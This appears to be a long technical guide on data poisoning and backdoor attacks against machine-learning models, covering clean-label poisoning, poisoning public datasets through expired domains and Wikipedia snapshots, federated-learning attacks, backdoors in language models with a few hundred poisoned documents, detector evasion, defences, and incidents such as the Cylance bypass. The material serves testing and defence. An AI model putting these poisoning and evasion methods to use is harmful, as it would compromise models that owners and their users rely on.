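The tester should also try the trigger on a model trained on clean data, because the trigger can lower accuracy even without poisoning. In another version of the attack, the backdoored network was trained to give a random wrong class to any sign with the yellow square. Its accuracy on such signs was 1.3%, but the square also lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%.

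Retraining on clean data didn't fully remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and adapted it to Swedish ones, and the trigger still lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. The trigger lowered the accuracy of a network adapted from a clean one from 72.7% to 70.2%. An owner who builds on a downloaded model therefore has to treat the model's publisher as a possible attacker.

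The attacker in these experiments controlled the whole training process, and so had more power than someone who only supplies data. Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the training settings to make the digit attack work. They also report success with "only 10%" of the digit training set poisoned, far more than most outsiders could contribute.

### Poison with correct labels

Careful labelling doesn't stop every attack. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made poisoned images that a person would label correctly. Suppose the attacker wants a particular photograph of an airplane, t, classified as a frog. They start with a photograph of a frog, b, and search for an image x that solves

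minimise ‖h(x) − h(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here h(x) is the list of features that the network calculates just before its final layer. The first term brings the new image close to the airplane in those features, while the second keeps it looking like the frog. The constant β balances the two. A person who sees the new image labels it "frog". When the owner retrains the network, the boundary moves to put this image on the frog side, and the airplane may end up on that side too, even though the attacker never altered its photograph.

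The attack worked best when the victim retrained only the final layer of an existing network. In a test with 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, adding one poisoned image made the classifier mislabel the chosen target in all 1,099 trials. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average. The attack succeeded every time partly because the final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, including the poisoned one, so it could fit every image exactly.

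Retraining all the layers made the attack harder, because the network could learn new features that separated the poisoned frog from the airplane. Shafahi and colleagues therefore used 50 base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This worked about 60% of the time when they wanted a bird classified as a dog. When they wanted an airplane classified as a frog, it worked on 53% of random targets and 70% of the targets the network had been least sure about.

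Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested how well this and other attacks survive ordinary training. They reproduced the frog attack with a 92% success rate, then changed the conditions:

- Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which is standard practice, reduced success to 51%.
- Using a mirror image of the target reduced it to 7%.
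- Training a network of a different design from the one the attacker had used reduced it to below 20%.

In the benchmark, the victim trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, each altered within the usual budget of 8/255. The frog attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time, and the newer Witches' Brew attack 26% of the time. The first results therefore overstated the danger of the frog attack, but a tester who tried only that attack would underestimate the danger of poisoning. The test should use the owner's real training recipe and more than one attack.

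### Getting poison into a public dataset

These experiments all begin with the poison already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could put it there. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the pictures themselves. Some of the domains have since expired, and anyone who buys one can put a new picture at the old address. Later users will download that picture with the original caption or label.

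An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, by buying $60 worth of expired domains. Older datasets had more expired domains. In three face datasets, 3.7% to 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, which is a concern for anyone training a face matcher on them.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether people still downloaded the lists by buying six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recording the requests for images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They returned no images, so the test did not affect anyone's model.

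Researchers simulated a poisoning attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. With 1,000 poisoned images (0.00025% of the dataset), the trained model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. That model learns to match pictures with captions, so the figure may not apply to a malware detector. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

Six of the datasets now include cryptographic hashes, which reveal any change to a file, but only if the download software checks them. Nearly all the download tools for two older face datasets ignored the hashes, so a poisoning test should include an altered file to see whether the owner's software rejects it.

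Another attack relies on timing. Volunteers often remove vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, but many developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the bad text stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer corrects the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves and expected bans and edit limits to keep a real attacker below that figure.

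Private datasets can have the same weakness. Suppose a mail service retrains its filter on user reports every Sunday at midnight, and its staff need two days to remove false reports. An attacker who submits false reports on Saturday will get many of them into the training data. The tester should therefore compare the time between submission and the data snapshot with the time that review normally takes.

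### When many parties train one model

In each round of federated learning, participants such as phones or banks train the shared model on private data and send back updates, which are lists of proposed changes to the weights. The server usually averages the updates. It never receives the data, so it can't inspect the data for poison.

A dishonest participant can poison its own data and then train normally, or it can write a false update, which can do much more damage. Suppose 49 honest participants propose raising one weight by 1, and a dishonest one proposes lowering it by 99. The average is (49 − 99)/50 = −1, so a single participant has reversed the change. The server can prevent this by limiting the size of each update (norm-bounding). With a limit of 2, the average would be (49 − 2)/50 = 0.94.

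Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that production systems resist poisoning far better than earlier papers suggested. Those papers typically assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of participants. Google's Gboard, a phone keyboard trained across its users' devices, has about a billion installations, so controlling even 25% would mean taking over about 250 million devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could realistically poison the data of up to 0.1% of participants, or break into up to 0.01% of devices to send false updates.

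At those levels, a server that simply averaged the updates got these accuracies:

| Task | No attack | Poisoned data from 0.1% | False updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With plain averaging, one dishonest participant in 10,000 can lower accuracy by ten percentage points, so Shejwalkar and colleagues seem generous in describing it as highly robust. Their argument is stronger for systems with a defence. Even with 1% of participants compromised, robust ways of combining updates kept the loss of accuracy below 1% in most settings, and norm-bounding protected about as well as more elaborate methods.

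But the experiments measured general damage rather than backdoors, which would be more useful to a thief who wants stolen-card payments approved. The researchers also assumed that the operator keeps out fake accounts. An owner who can't keep them out should test with a larger share of dishonest participants.

For small groups of companies, such as banks, they found poisoned data completely ineffective. They consider false updates unlikely there because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. Testing the model can't confirm that judgement about the members. In a group of ten banks, one compromised member would control 10% of the updates, so the operator should probably simulate false updates from one member anyway.

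### A number or a percentage?

Researchers often describe the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data, and *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) still defines it that way. If an attack needs 0.1% of the data, collecting ten times as much clean data forces the attacker to supply about ten times as much poison, but the extra data gives no protection if the attack needs 300 examples whatever the size of the dataset.

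Experiments on language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Other attacks can require a different number. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on one language model, in which no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data.

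Classifier studies from 2025 and 2026 only partly support measuring exposure by the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) raised the poisoned share from 0.5% to 10% on three text datasets. On IMDB film reviews, nearly every attempt succeeded once the share reached 1% or 2%. On a hate-speech dataset, success rose from zero at 0.5% to about 60% at 10%. This difference is evidence against using one percentage for all datasets. But within each dataset, the number of poisoned examples rose with the share, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

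In theory, a poisoning attack can need very few examples. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) concerns attacks that need only one. It also reviews earlier results in which the number needed ranges from a constant to an amount proportional to the size of the training set. The single malware file at 292 shows how one example can be enough if the attacker can make it extreme.

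Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how the poisoned share and the strength of the trigger trade off in a simplified classifier. Let π be the share of one class that the attacker poisons, and α the trigger strength needed for a given success rate. For small shares,

α is proportional to 1/π^(1/2) if the model's features are fixed

α is proportional to 1/π^(1/4) if the model learns its features

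If the poisoned share of the training data falls to a hundredth of its previous value, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against a model with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong against one that learns its features. The share therefore still matters for a model that learns its features, but not very much. If the owner's dataset grows twentyfold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger would have to be about 2.1 times as strong against such a model. If the attack's success depended only on the number of poisoned examples, the trigger would not have to be any stronger.

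Seddik and Seddik tested poisoning of 1% to 36% of the training set, mostly on artificial data with the same averages and variation as real image sets. The fraud gang in the earlier example poisoned 0.015%, far below that range. Their formulas assume unlimited training data, so the formulas can't show whether an attack needs some minimum number of poisoned examples.

The earlier spam and fraud examples suggest that the answer depends partly on how common the trigger is in honest data. In the spam example, 190 of the 200 original messages with "prize" were spam, so the attacker needed more than 180 false examples to bring the estimated chance of spam below 50%. With ten times as much honest mail, they would need more than 1,800, so the percentage matters. The fraud gang's trigger was a combination of order details that no honest customer used. Extra honest payments wouldn't contradict the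 false labels, so the gang might need only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. For instance, if a decision tree can't create a branch for fewer than 100 payments, the gang needs about 100, whether the bank trains on 200,000 payments or 2 million.

A tester can check whether an attack depends on the number or the share of poisoned examples by varying the two separately. For the fraud model, the tester could add 100, 300 and 1,000 poisoned payments in turn to each of three training sets, containing 200,000, 600,000 and 2 million payments. If 300 work equally well in all three sets, the attack depends on the number. If it needs 100 in the smallest set and 1,000 in the largest, it depends on the share. The report should give both the number and the share, because Schwarzschild and colleagues found no consistent trend when they kept the share at 1% and changed the size of the dataset.

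### Running the test

The test starts with a list of everyone who can write to the training data or the labels. *DeBackdoor* (2025) also counts changes to the training algorithm and the model's weights among the ways to plant a backdoor, so the list should include people who can make those changes. For the bank's fraud model, it might look like this:

| Who can write | What they control | What to simulate |
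|---|---|---|
| Customers | Payments, and whether they dispute them | A backdoor planted with undisputed payments, and floods of false disputes |
| Shops | Order details | A backdoor with an unusual order detail as its trigger |
| Investigators or an outside labelling firm | Labels | Random label flips, then carefully chosen ones |
| A company that sells fraud data | Examples and labels | All the attacks above, up to the size of the purchase |
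| The publisher of a pre-trained model | The starting weights | A backdoored model retrained on the bank's clean data |
| Engineers or a cloud training service | Data, code and settings | A backdoor planted with full control of training |

The tester then works through the list:

1. Set a limit for each writer, based on how many examples they could add before the next retraining and what that would cost them.
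2. Set aside test data that none of the writers could have touched. If poisoned payments also enter the test set, their false labels will make the poisoned model look accurate.
3. Train several honest models with different random starting weights. If their accuracy varies by 0.3 points, a drop of 0.2 points after poisoning means very little.
4. Add poison in increasing amounts, such as 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples, and run the owner's normal cleaning and training each time.
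5. Repeat each amount with new random targets and starting weights.

For each amount of poisoned data, the report should give clean accuracy, attack success rate and the range across repeated runs. As in an evasion test, the success rate should count only inputs that a clean model classifies correctly. If a clean model declines 950 of 1,000 stolen-card payments containing the trigger, and the poisoned model approves 665 of those 950, the success rate is 70%.

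Each poisoned model counts as one trial, however many inputs the tester tries on it. Testing one model on ten thousand payments can measure its backdoor precisely, but it doesn't show how often the same attack would succeed after another retraining. Schwarzschild and colleagues used 100 trials in most of their tests. At a success rate of 60%, 100 trials give a standard error of about five percentage points, while 30 trials give about nine. If all 100 trials fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

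A large model may be too expensive to train 100 times, so the tester can use a tenth of the data instead. If the full attack would add 300 examples, one set of runs should add all 300 and another should add 30, to keep the percentage of poisoned examples the same. The result for the full dataset will probably lie between the two, and a few full-size runs can check this.

The number of samples needed is the smallest number that reaches a success rate chosen before the test. Suppose the bank decides that an attack works if at least half the retrained models approve more than 50% of the stolen-card payments that a model trained on clean data would decline. If 100 poisoned payments produce such a model in one run out of ten and 300 do so in eight out of ten, the number needed is between 100 and 300. The bank can compare this with the limit for each writer. A gang that can make 300 undisputed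 payments before the next retraining has enough, and it recovers most of the money because the payments go to its own shop.

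## How to prevent and detect poisoning

It is easiest to stop the fraud gang before its sham payments reach the training set. After that, the bank has to find a pattern it has never seen, and some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. Model owners therefore also need a way to undo the damage.

### Before training

MITRE lists several controls on where data comes from and who can change it.

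| Control | ATLAS mitigation | What it helps with | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A history of each dataset's source and every later change | M0025 | Finding the models that used a bad batch | Poison from a source the owner trusts |
| A list of everything used to build the model (an AI bill of materials) | M0023 | Finding products that contain a bad component | A component nobody knows is bad |
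| Cryptographic hashes of data and model files | M0014 | Spotting changes since somebody recorded the hash | Poison already in the file by then |
| Digital signatures on those records | M0013 | Spotting forged records | A dishonest signer |
| Access limits on training data | M0005 | Keeping out outsiders and staff with no reason to edit | Customers whose ordinary behaviour creates the data |

None of these measures would stop the gang, because anyone with a bank account can create payment records. But the bank can let only its investigators overrule a label, and it can cap how many payments each shop contributes. If no shop may supply more than 20 payments to a training set, the gang needs 15 shops to insert 300. The cap also discards legitimate payments from big shops, so the bank may want a higher cap for shops it has known for years.

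Waiting before training on new data gives other evidence time to arrive. A mail service whose staff need two days to remove false reports should train only on reports at least two days old. If the bank keeps new payments out of the training data for 60 days, investigators have time to notice that a shop's customers all opened their accounts in the same week. But the wait also delays training on the disputes that would make the model block the gang again.

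The bank could use "fraud" labels immediately and hold back only the "genuine" ones. It would then have to correct for the missing genuine payments, or the model would learn that recent payments are mostly fraudulent. False disputes filed by a saboteur would also enter the training data without delay.

Random audits of labels are unlikely to find rare poison unless they are very large. An audit of 1,000 of the bank's 2 million payments has a 14% chance of including even one of the 300 sham ones, and a 95% chance requires auditing about 20,000. It's better to audit where the risk is concentrated. If all 300 are among 30,000 payments at newly registered shops, 1,000 checks there should include about ten, though the auditor still has to recognise them. Clean-label poison, such as the altered frog photographs, has the correct label, so it passes any label audit.

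### Filtering the training data

ATLAS covers data filters under Sanitize Training Data (M0007), and MITRE advises owners to repeat the cleaning for models that keep learning. The simplest filters clip outliers, as in the earlier malware example. Reject On Negative Impact, an early method for spam filters, adds each example to the training set and rejects it if accuracy falls. This can catch examples that do visible harm, but it would probably miss the gang's payments, because even all 300 together hardly change the fraud model's accuracy.

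Another option is to ignore the examples that the model fits worst, since wrong labels are often hard to fit. This does not stop a backdoor once the model has learned the trigger, because the model then fits the poisoned examples very well.

Spectral signatures, a filter designed for backdoors, uses the features that a network has learned:

1. Train the network once on all the data.
2. For each class, record the features h(x) from just before the final layer, and subtract the class average.
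3. Find the direction v in which these features vary most.
4. Score each example by (v · (h(x) − average))², remove the highest scores and retrain.

Suppose a class has 1,000 images, 50 of them poisoned. In one direction the honest images have a variance of 1, and the poisoned ones lie 6 units away. The variance of the whole class in that direction is

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 2.71

If no other direction has a variance above 1.5, v points towards the poison. The poisoned images then score about 33 on average, compared with about 1 for clean images. With only five poisoned images, the variance falls to 1.18, and the filter may choose a direction unrelated to the attack and remove clean images.

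Activation clustering starts from the same features but divides each class into two groups. If one group is much smaller, the owner inspects it. A class without poisoned data can also split unevenly, for instance when it contains a few business accounts among thousands of personal ones.

Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments by Severi and colleagues in which neither method was effective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. An attacker who knows about the filter can also try to make poisoned examples produce the same features as unpoisoned ones. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes how this weakens SCAn, another detector that relies on the two having different features.

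A more basic difficulty, shown by Khaddaj and colleagues, is that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural pattern unless the defender assumes something about the attack. For example, a good fraud model should learn that an odd combination of order details belongs to one reliable corporate customer, but the gang's trigger is also an odd combination of order details.

### Testing the trained model

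Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class t, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to t:

minimise the average of L(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + λ × (size of m)

Here Δ is the pattern, m is a mask that sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image, and λ sets how much weight is given to keeping the patch small. A backdoor gives the network a shortcut into the target class, so an unusually small patch should be enough to move images into that class.

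Suppose the patches for ten classes cover 92, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 99, and the median distance from it is 4. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, which gives 5.93, and divides each patch's distance from the median by the result. The 20-pixel patch scores 79/5.93 = 13.3, above the usual cut-off of 2.

This comparison can't work for a malware detector with two classes. The two patch sizes are equally far from their median, so each patch gets a score of 1/1.4826 = 0.67, however different the sizes are. The owner would have to compare the patches with those from clean models trained in the same way.

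Even with many classes, Neural Cleanse can miss a trigger spread over the whole image, such as a faint overlay or a slight warping. Among newer methods, FeatureRE looks for the trigger in the network's features, and UNICORN searches both features and pixels. MNTD instead trains a second classifier to recognise backdoored models. It also works on tabular data, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, the owner first has to train thousands of example models.

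The owner can prune a network by removing neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. The owner then fine-tunes the network, training it a little further on clean data, to recover lost accuracy. An attacker who controls training can place the backdoor in neurons that ordinary inputs also use, so pruning them ruins the model. Latent backdoors are built to survive fine-tuning of the last few layers. In an ensemble of decision trees, the owner could cut branches that few trusted examples reach, though some of those branches may detect rare kinds of fraud.

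### How well the defences do now

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Only about 58% of the defences had been tested against an adaptive attacker, and most tests used small image datasets. The researchers then ran more than 3,000 experiments. The table gives average results for four defences on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The middle columns show how often attacks still succeeded when the attacker poisoned 0.5%, 5% or 20% of the training data.

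| Defence | Method | 0.5% | 5% | 20% | Ordinary accuracy at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Filters examples by their learned features | 41.4% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 55.0% |
| Metasift | Selects a clean subset of the data | 8.3% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| NAD | Retrains the network with a fine-tuned copy as its teacher | 32.0% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 61.8% |
| PDB | Plants the owner's own backdoor to override the attacker's | 34.3% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 62.2% |

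Even NAD and PDB, among the best defences on this dataset, let at least a fifth of attacks succeed. Metasift destroyed the model's accuracy here, but on the much larger ImageNet it was the only defence to cut attack success to below 1% while keeping accuracy at about 71%. Abad and colleagues used every method's default settings, which probably understates how well some of them work. But a bank whose data looks nothing like photographs can't assume the defaults will suit it either. Attack success also varied widely between repeated runs for more than half the defences, so a single good result is weak evidence that a defence works.

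In a separate test on ten poisoned models, detectors including Neural Cleanse found successful BadNets attacks but missed successful attacks that used Narcissus, a clean-label method. A supplier who reports "no backdoor found" should therefore name the attacks used to check the detector.

Training a backdoor to evade a detector can make the backdoor less effective. *SpecGuard* (2026) tested a detector for language models against attackers who trained their backdoor to suppress the warning signal. As they suppressed it more strongly, detection fell towards chance, but attack success also fell, to 23%, then 6%, then zero. With milder suppression, the backdoor stayed fully effective, and the detector still ranked a triggered query above a clean one 92% of the time. The signal comes from the way language models generate text, so these figures don't carry over to a fraud model. They do give defenders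 some reason to test whether a backdoor that evades their own detector still works.

### A certificate from splitting the data

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Vassilev and colleagues list as a certified defence, limits the damage from poisoned data without identifying it. The owner splits the training data into, say, 250 parts, trains one model on each, and uses the models' most common prediction.

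Suppose 160 models vote "fraud" and 90 vote "genuine", with ties going to "fraud". Each training example belongs to one part, so adding or removing an example can change only one model's vote. At worst, that vote switches from "fraud" to "genuine", which narrows the lead of 70 by two.

| Examples added or removed | "Fraud" | "Genuine" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 90 | Fraud |
| 35 | 125 | 125 | Fraud, by the tie rule |
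| 36 | 124 | 126 | Genuine |

An attacker therefore cannot change the result by adding or removing up to 35 examples in total, whichever ones they choose. If ties went to "genuine", the limit would be 34. Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, possibly in a different part, so the certificate covers only 17 altered examples.

The proof holds only under three conditions. First, the rule that assigns an example to a part must use only that example's content, such as a hash of it. If the owner assigns rows by their position in a file, one extra row near the top moves all the later ones. Second, each model's training must be repeatable, with fixed random settings. Third, the models must not share anything the attacker could influence. If a bank builds all 250 models on the same downloaded network, that network's publisher could change every vote.

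Even a unanimous vote of 250 models guarantees a prediction against at most 125 changes, so the gang's 300 payments are over the limit. Covering all 300 would take at least 600 models. The gang might still fail in practice, because 300 payments spread over 250 parts leave each model with only one or two examples of the trigger.

Splitting the training data lowers accuracy, since each model learns from only 0.4% of it, but how much depends heavily on the classifier. The nearest-centre malware detector described earlier, trained on 1,000 files from each class, missed 2.3% of malware. A single model trained on four files from each class misses 3.0% on average, but the vote evens out the models' errors and brings the figure back to about 2.3%. Thirty extreme files at a value of 100 let 29% of malware past the original detector. They can spoil at most 30 of the 250 models, so the vote would miss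 only about 2.6%.

A deep network would lose far more accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of the 250 networks would have to learn ten classes from about 200 images. Using 50 parts would give each network 1,000 images but lower the highest possible certificate to 25. The owner can measure the loss in accuracy by comparing the split model with an ordinary one on trusted test data.

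### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. It uses the key to sell applicants a service that changes a few digits of an application so that the classifier approves the loan. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, no efficient test can tell this model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

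They built the backdoor in two ways:

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models it works on | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| What the firm does | Adds a check for a secret digital signature in the input | Trains as instructed but rigs the random numbers |
| What the tester can have | Answers to queries | The weights and the training data |
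| Assumption | One-way functions exist: calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse | Certain lattice problems are hard, or the planted clique problem is |
| Can others copy it? | No, even after seeing examples | Yes, after seeing one input before and after the change |

A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier treats part of each application, such as the last digits of the amounts, as a signature for the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its answer. Test data will practically never contain a valid signature. Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't produce an input that passes it.

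Nobody has proved the assumptions, though much of modern cryptography depends on similar ones. The result also applies only to attackers who train or supply the model, whereas the fraud gang only contributes data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that methods such as spectral signatures could probably detect an attack through data.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, supports part of that view with a proof. If the attacker works only through the labels of poisoned examples, those examples must be enough to teach a model which inputs carry the trigger. An owner with full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the same kind can repeat the training and learn the rule. Once the bank has collected enough disputed payments, it could reconstruct the gang's trigger. The proof doesn't help the bank discover the backdoor before the gang uses it. It also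 doesn't cover attacks that tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret rule.

Backdoors in downloaded models have become harder to detect. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended undetectable backdoors to the deep image networks used in practice. They make small changes to some of a trained network's weights and cover them with random noise. They prove that detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as a statistical problem widely believed to be intractable. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked at least 93% of the time on three network designs, and the detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN did little better than guessing.

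The proof compares the backdoored network with a harmless copy that has similar noise in its weights. It doesn't cover a buyer who has the original file and can compare hashes. The attack also lowered the networks' accuracy by roughly 1.5 to 8.5 points, which a buyer with a reliable benchmark might notice. The risk is greatest when the supplier is the only source of the model.

Fine-tuning a suspect model doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues found that it reduced attack success inconsistently, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent never changes it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest remedies that don't require finding the backdoor. A supplier can prove that it ran the agreed training, but the proof must also cover the random numbers. The owner can also apply randomized smoothing, but this works only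 if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and a supplier who knows the noise level can plan for it. An owner who can train the model in-house avoids the risk of a dishonest supplier.

### Responding to a suspected attack

An owner who saves only the latest model has nothing to go back to. One with old models, the data behind each and a record of sources can work through five steps:

1. Stop automatic retraining, and save the current model, data and logs as evidence.
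2. Find the first affected version. If the bank has 52 weekly models and the fault persisted once it appeared, six tests are enough. Each test tries the suspicious payments on the middle version of those still in doubt.
3. Roll back to a version trained before the attacker's first contribution. It will miss newer kinds of fraud, so investigators may have to review more payments by hand for a while.
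4. Trace the fault to its source. Poison forensics, a method that Vassilev and colleagues describe, works back from an error to the training examples responsible. The source records then show what else came from the same shop or labeller.
5. Remove the poison, retrain from scratch, and repeat the tests on data the attacker couldn't reach.

Retraining works only if the owner finds enough of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that any examples the owner misses can plant the trigger again. In experiments reported in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples didn't undo the damage. If the bank found 80% of the gang's payments, 60 would remain. The bank would be safer dropping everything from the gang's shop, including payments that look honest.

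Retraining a model without the poisoned examples can take a lot of computing, so researchers have tried to remove the examples' influence from the finished model, a process called machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods with a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. None reliably matched retraining.

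The results depended on the attack. When 750 poisoned images were used in CIFAR-10 to cause general damage, accuracy was 81.7%, and retraining without them raised it to 89.2%. The simplest method, further training on the remaining clean data, reached 87.7%, closing about four-fifths of that gap. Two methods that train the model away from the poison reduced its accuracy to chance. Further training on clean data typically failed against targeted poisoning even though ordinary accuracy looked good, so an owner who checks only accuracy could easily put a compromised model back into service.

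Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons: poison shifts the weights further than ordinary examples do, and it shifts them partly in directions that clean data doesn't affect, so more training on clean data barely corrects the shift. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied with the type of attack and its settings.

One possible advantage of unlearning over retraining is that it can work when only some of the poison has been identified. In the *Corrective Machine Unlearning* experiments, Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights most closely tied to the known poison, removed a BadNets backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned examples identified. Schoepf and Foster's version of the method cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. An owner who knows only part of the poison could try unlearning alongside retraining, but should run the same backdoor tests on the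 repaired model as on any other suspect model.

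## Documented attacks on deployed systems

Criminals and researchers have both fooled classifiers that companies and governments rely on. The crimes show which attacks people will carry out for money, but published accounts of them often give few details. Researchers tend to describe their attacks in more technical detail, but they choose their own targets and stop before anyone loses money.

The table sorts the main cases by who was behind them and gives the losses where there is a figure. MITRE divides its ATLAS case studies slightly differently, into incidents and exercises. It classes the Clearview AI break-in as an incident, for example, although security researchers carried it out.

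| Case | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax fraud, from 2018 | Criminals | Face check on a tax platform | Fake invoices with a face value of $76.2 million; actual loss unknown |
| ID.me fraud, 2020–21 | One criminal | Identity checks for unemployment benefits | Theft of at least $3.4 million |
| Phishing logos, 2022 | Unknown criminals | Phishing detector | Pages got past one model, but the rest of the detector caught them |
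| ProKYC, 2024 | Criminal group | Identity checks at financial companies | Sale of a deepfake tool; no loss figure |
| Skynet, 2025 | Unknown malware author | Malware detectors that use language models | Failure against the models that researchers tried |
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users | Chatbot | Offensive posts and a shutdown within a day; no loss figure |
| VirusTotal samples, 2020 | Unknown | Shared malware data | Several security companies labelled broken files as ransomware; no loss figure |
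| Cylance, 2019 | Researchers | Malware detector | Bypass for 50% to 90% of malware, depending on the test |
| Proofpoint, 2019 | Researchers | Spam filter | Better scores for malicious emails |
| Azure, 2020 | Microsoft's red team | Internal cloud service | Successful evasion; no success rate |
| Face identification, 2020 | MITRE's red team | Commercial service | The wrong answer the team wanted, from a printed pattern |
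| Mobile apps, 2021 | Researchers | Models inside Android apps | 54 apps open to a backdoor |
| Kaspersky, 2021 | The company's own researchers | Network similar to its malware detector | About 89% of malware escaped detection |
| Open registries, 2023 | Trend Micro | Stored AI models | About 70% of 8,000 registries allowed outsiders to make changes |
| Mobile face check, 2024 | iProov's red team | Face verification service | A live deepfake passed |

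### Cylance's malware detector

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that uses a neural network to tell malware from harmless programs. The researchers had the product on their own computers, as any customer would. According to MITRE, they also read the company's patents and public talks, then used the product's logs to work out which features of a file improved its score.

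Skylight found that Cylance's product had a second model that could overrule the first, and that the product was strongly biased towards a popular video game. SC Media reported that Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of safe programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Skylight added text from the game to the end of malware files. The malware still worked because it never used the text, but the product now classified most of the files as harmless.

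Estimates of the success rate vary. Skylight's announcement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, gives 100% for the top ten malware of May 2019 and close to 90% for a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported rate of about 85%, but notes that Cylance measured only 50% in its own tests. The difference matters less than it seems, because an attacker who owns the product can test each altered file beforehand and send out only the ones that pass.

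Skylight gave Cylance no warning before publishing, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). Three days later, Cylance automatically sent customers a patch. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight.

Cylance said it had fully fixed the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, thought the patch would block the specific text Skylight used, but that attackers could almost certainly still evade detection by exploiting the remaining features. It advised customers to add other layers of detection. ATLAS dates the case to 7 September 2019, seven weeks after the attack was published on 18 July, so a search of old logs for it would need to start from the earlier date.

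### Proofpoint's spam scores

Pearce and Landers attacked Proofpoint's email scoring system by building a copy of its model. The system wrote its scores into email headers, which anyone can read. According to MITRE, the researchers sent many emails through the system, collected the scores, and trained a neural network to predict them from the words in each email. They then looked for words that raised or lowered the predicted score, and used what they learned to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real system.

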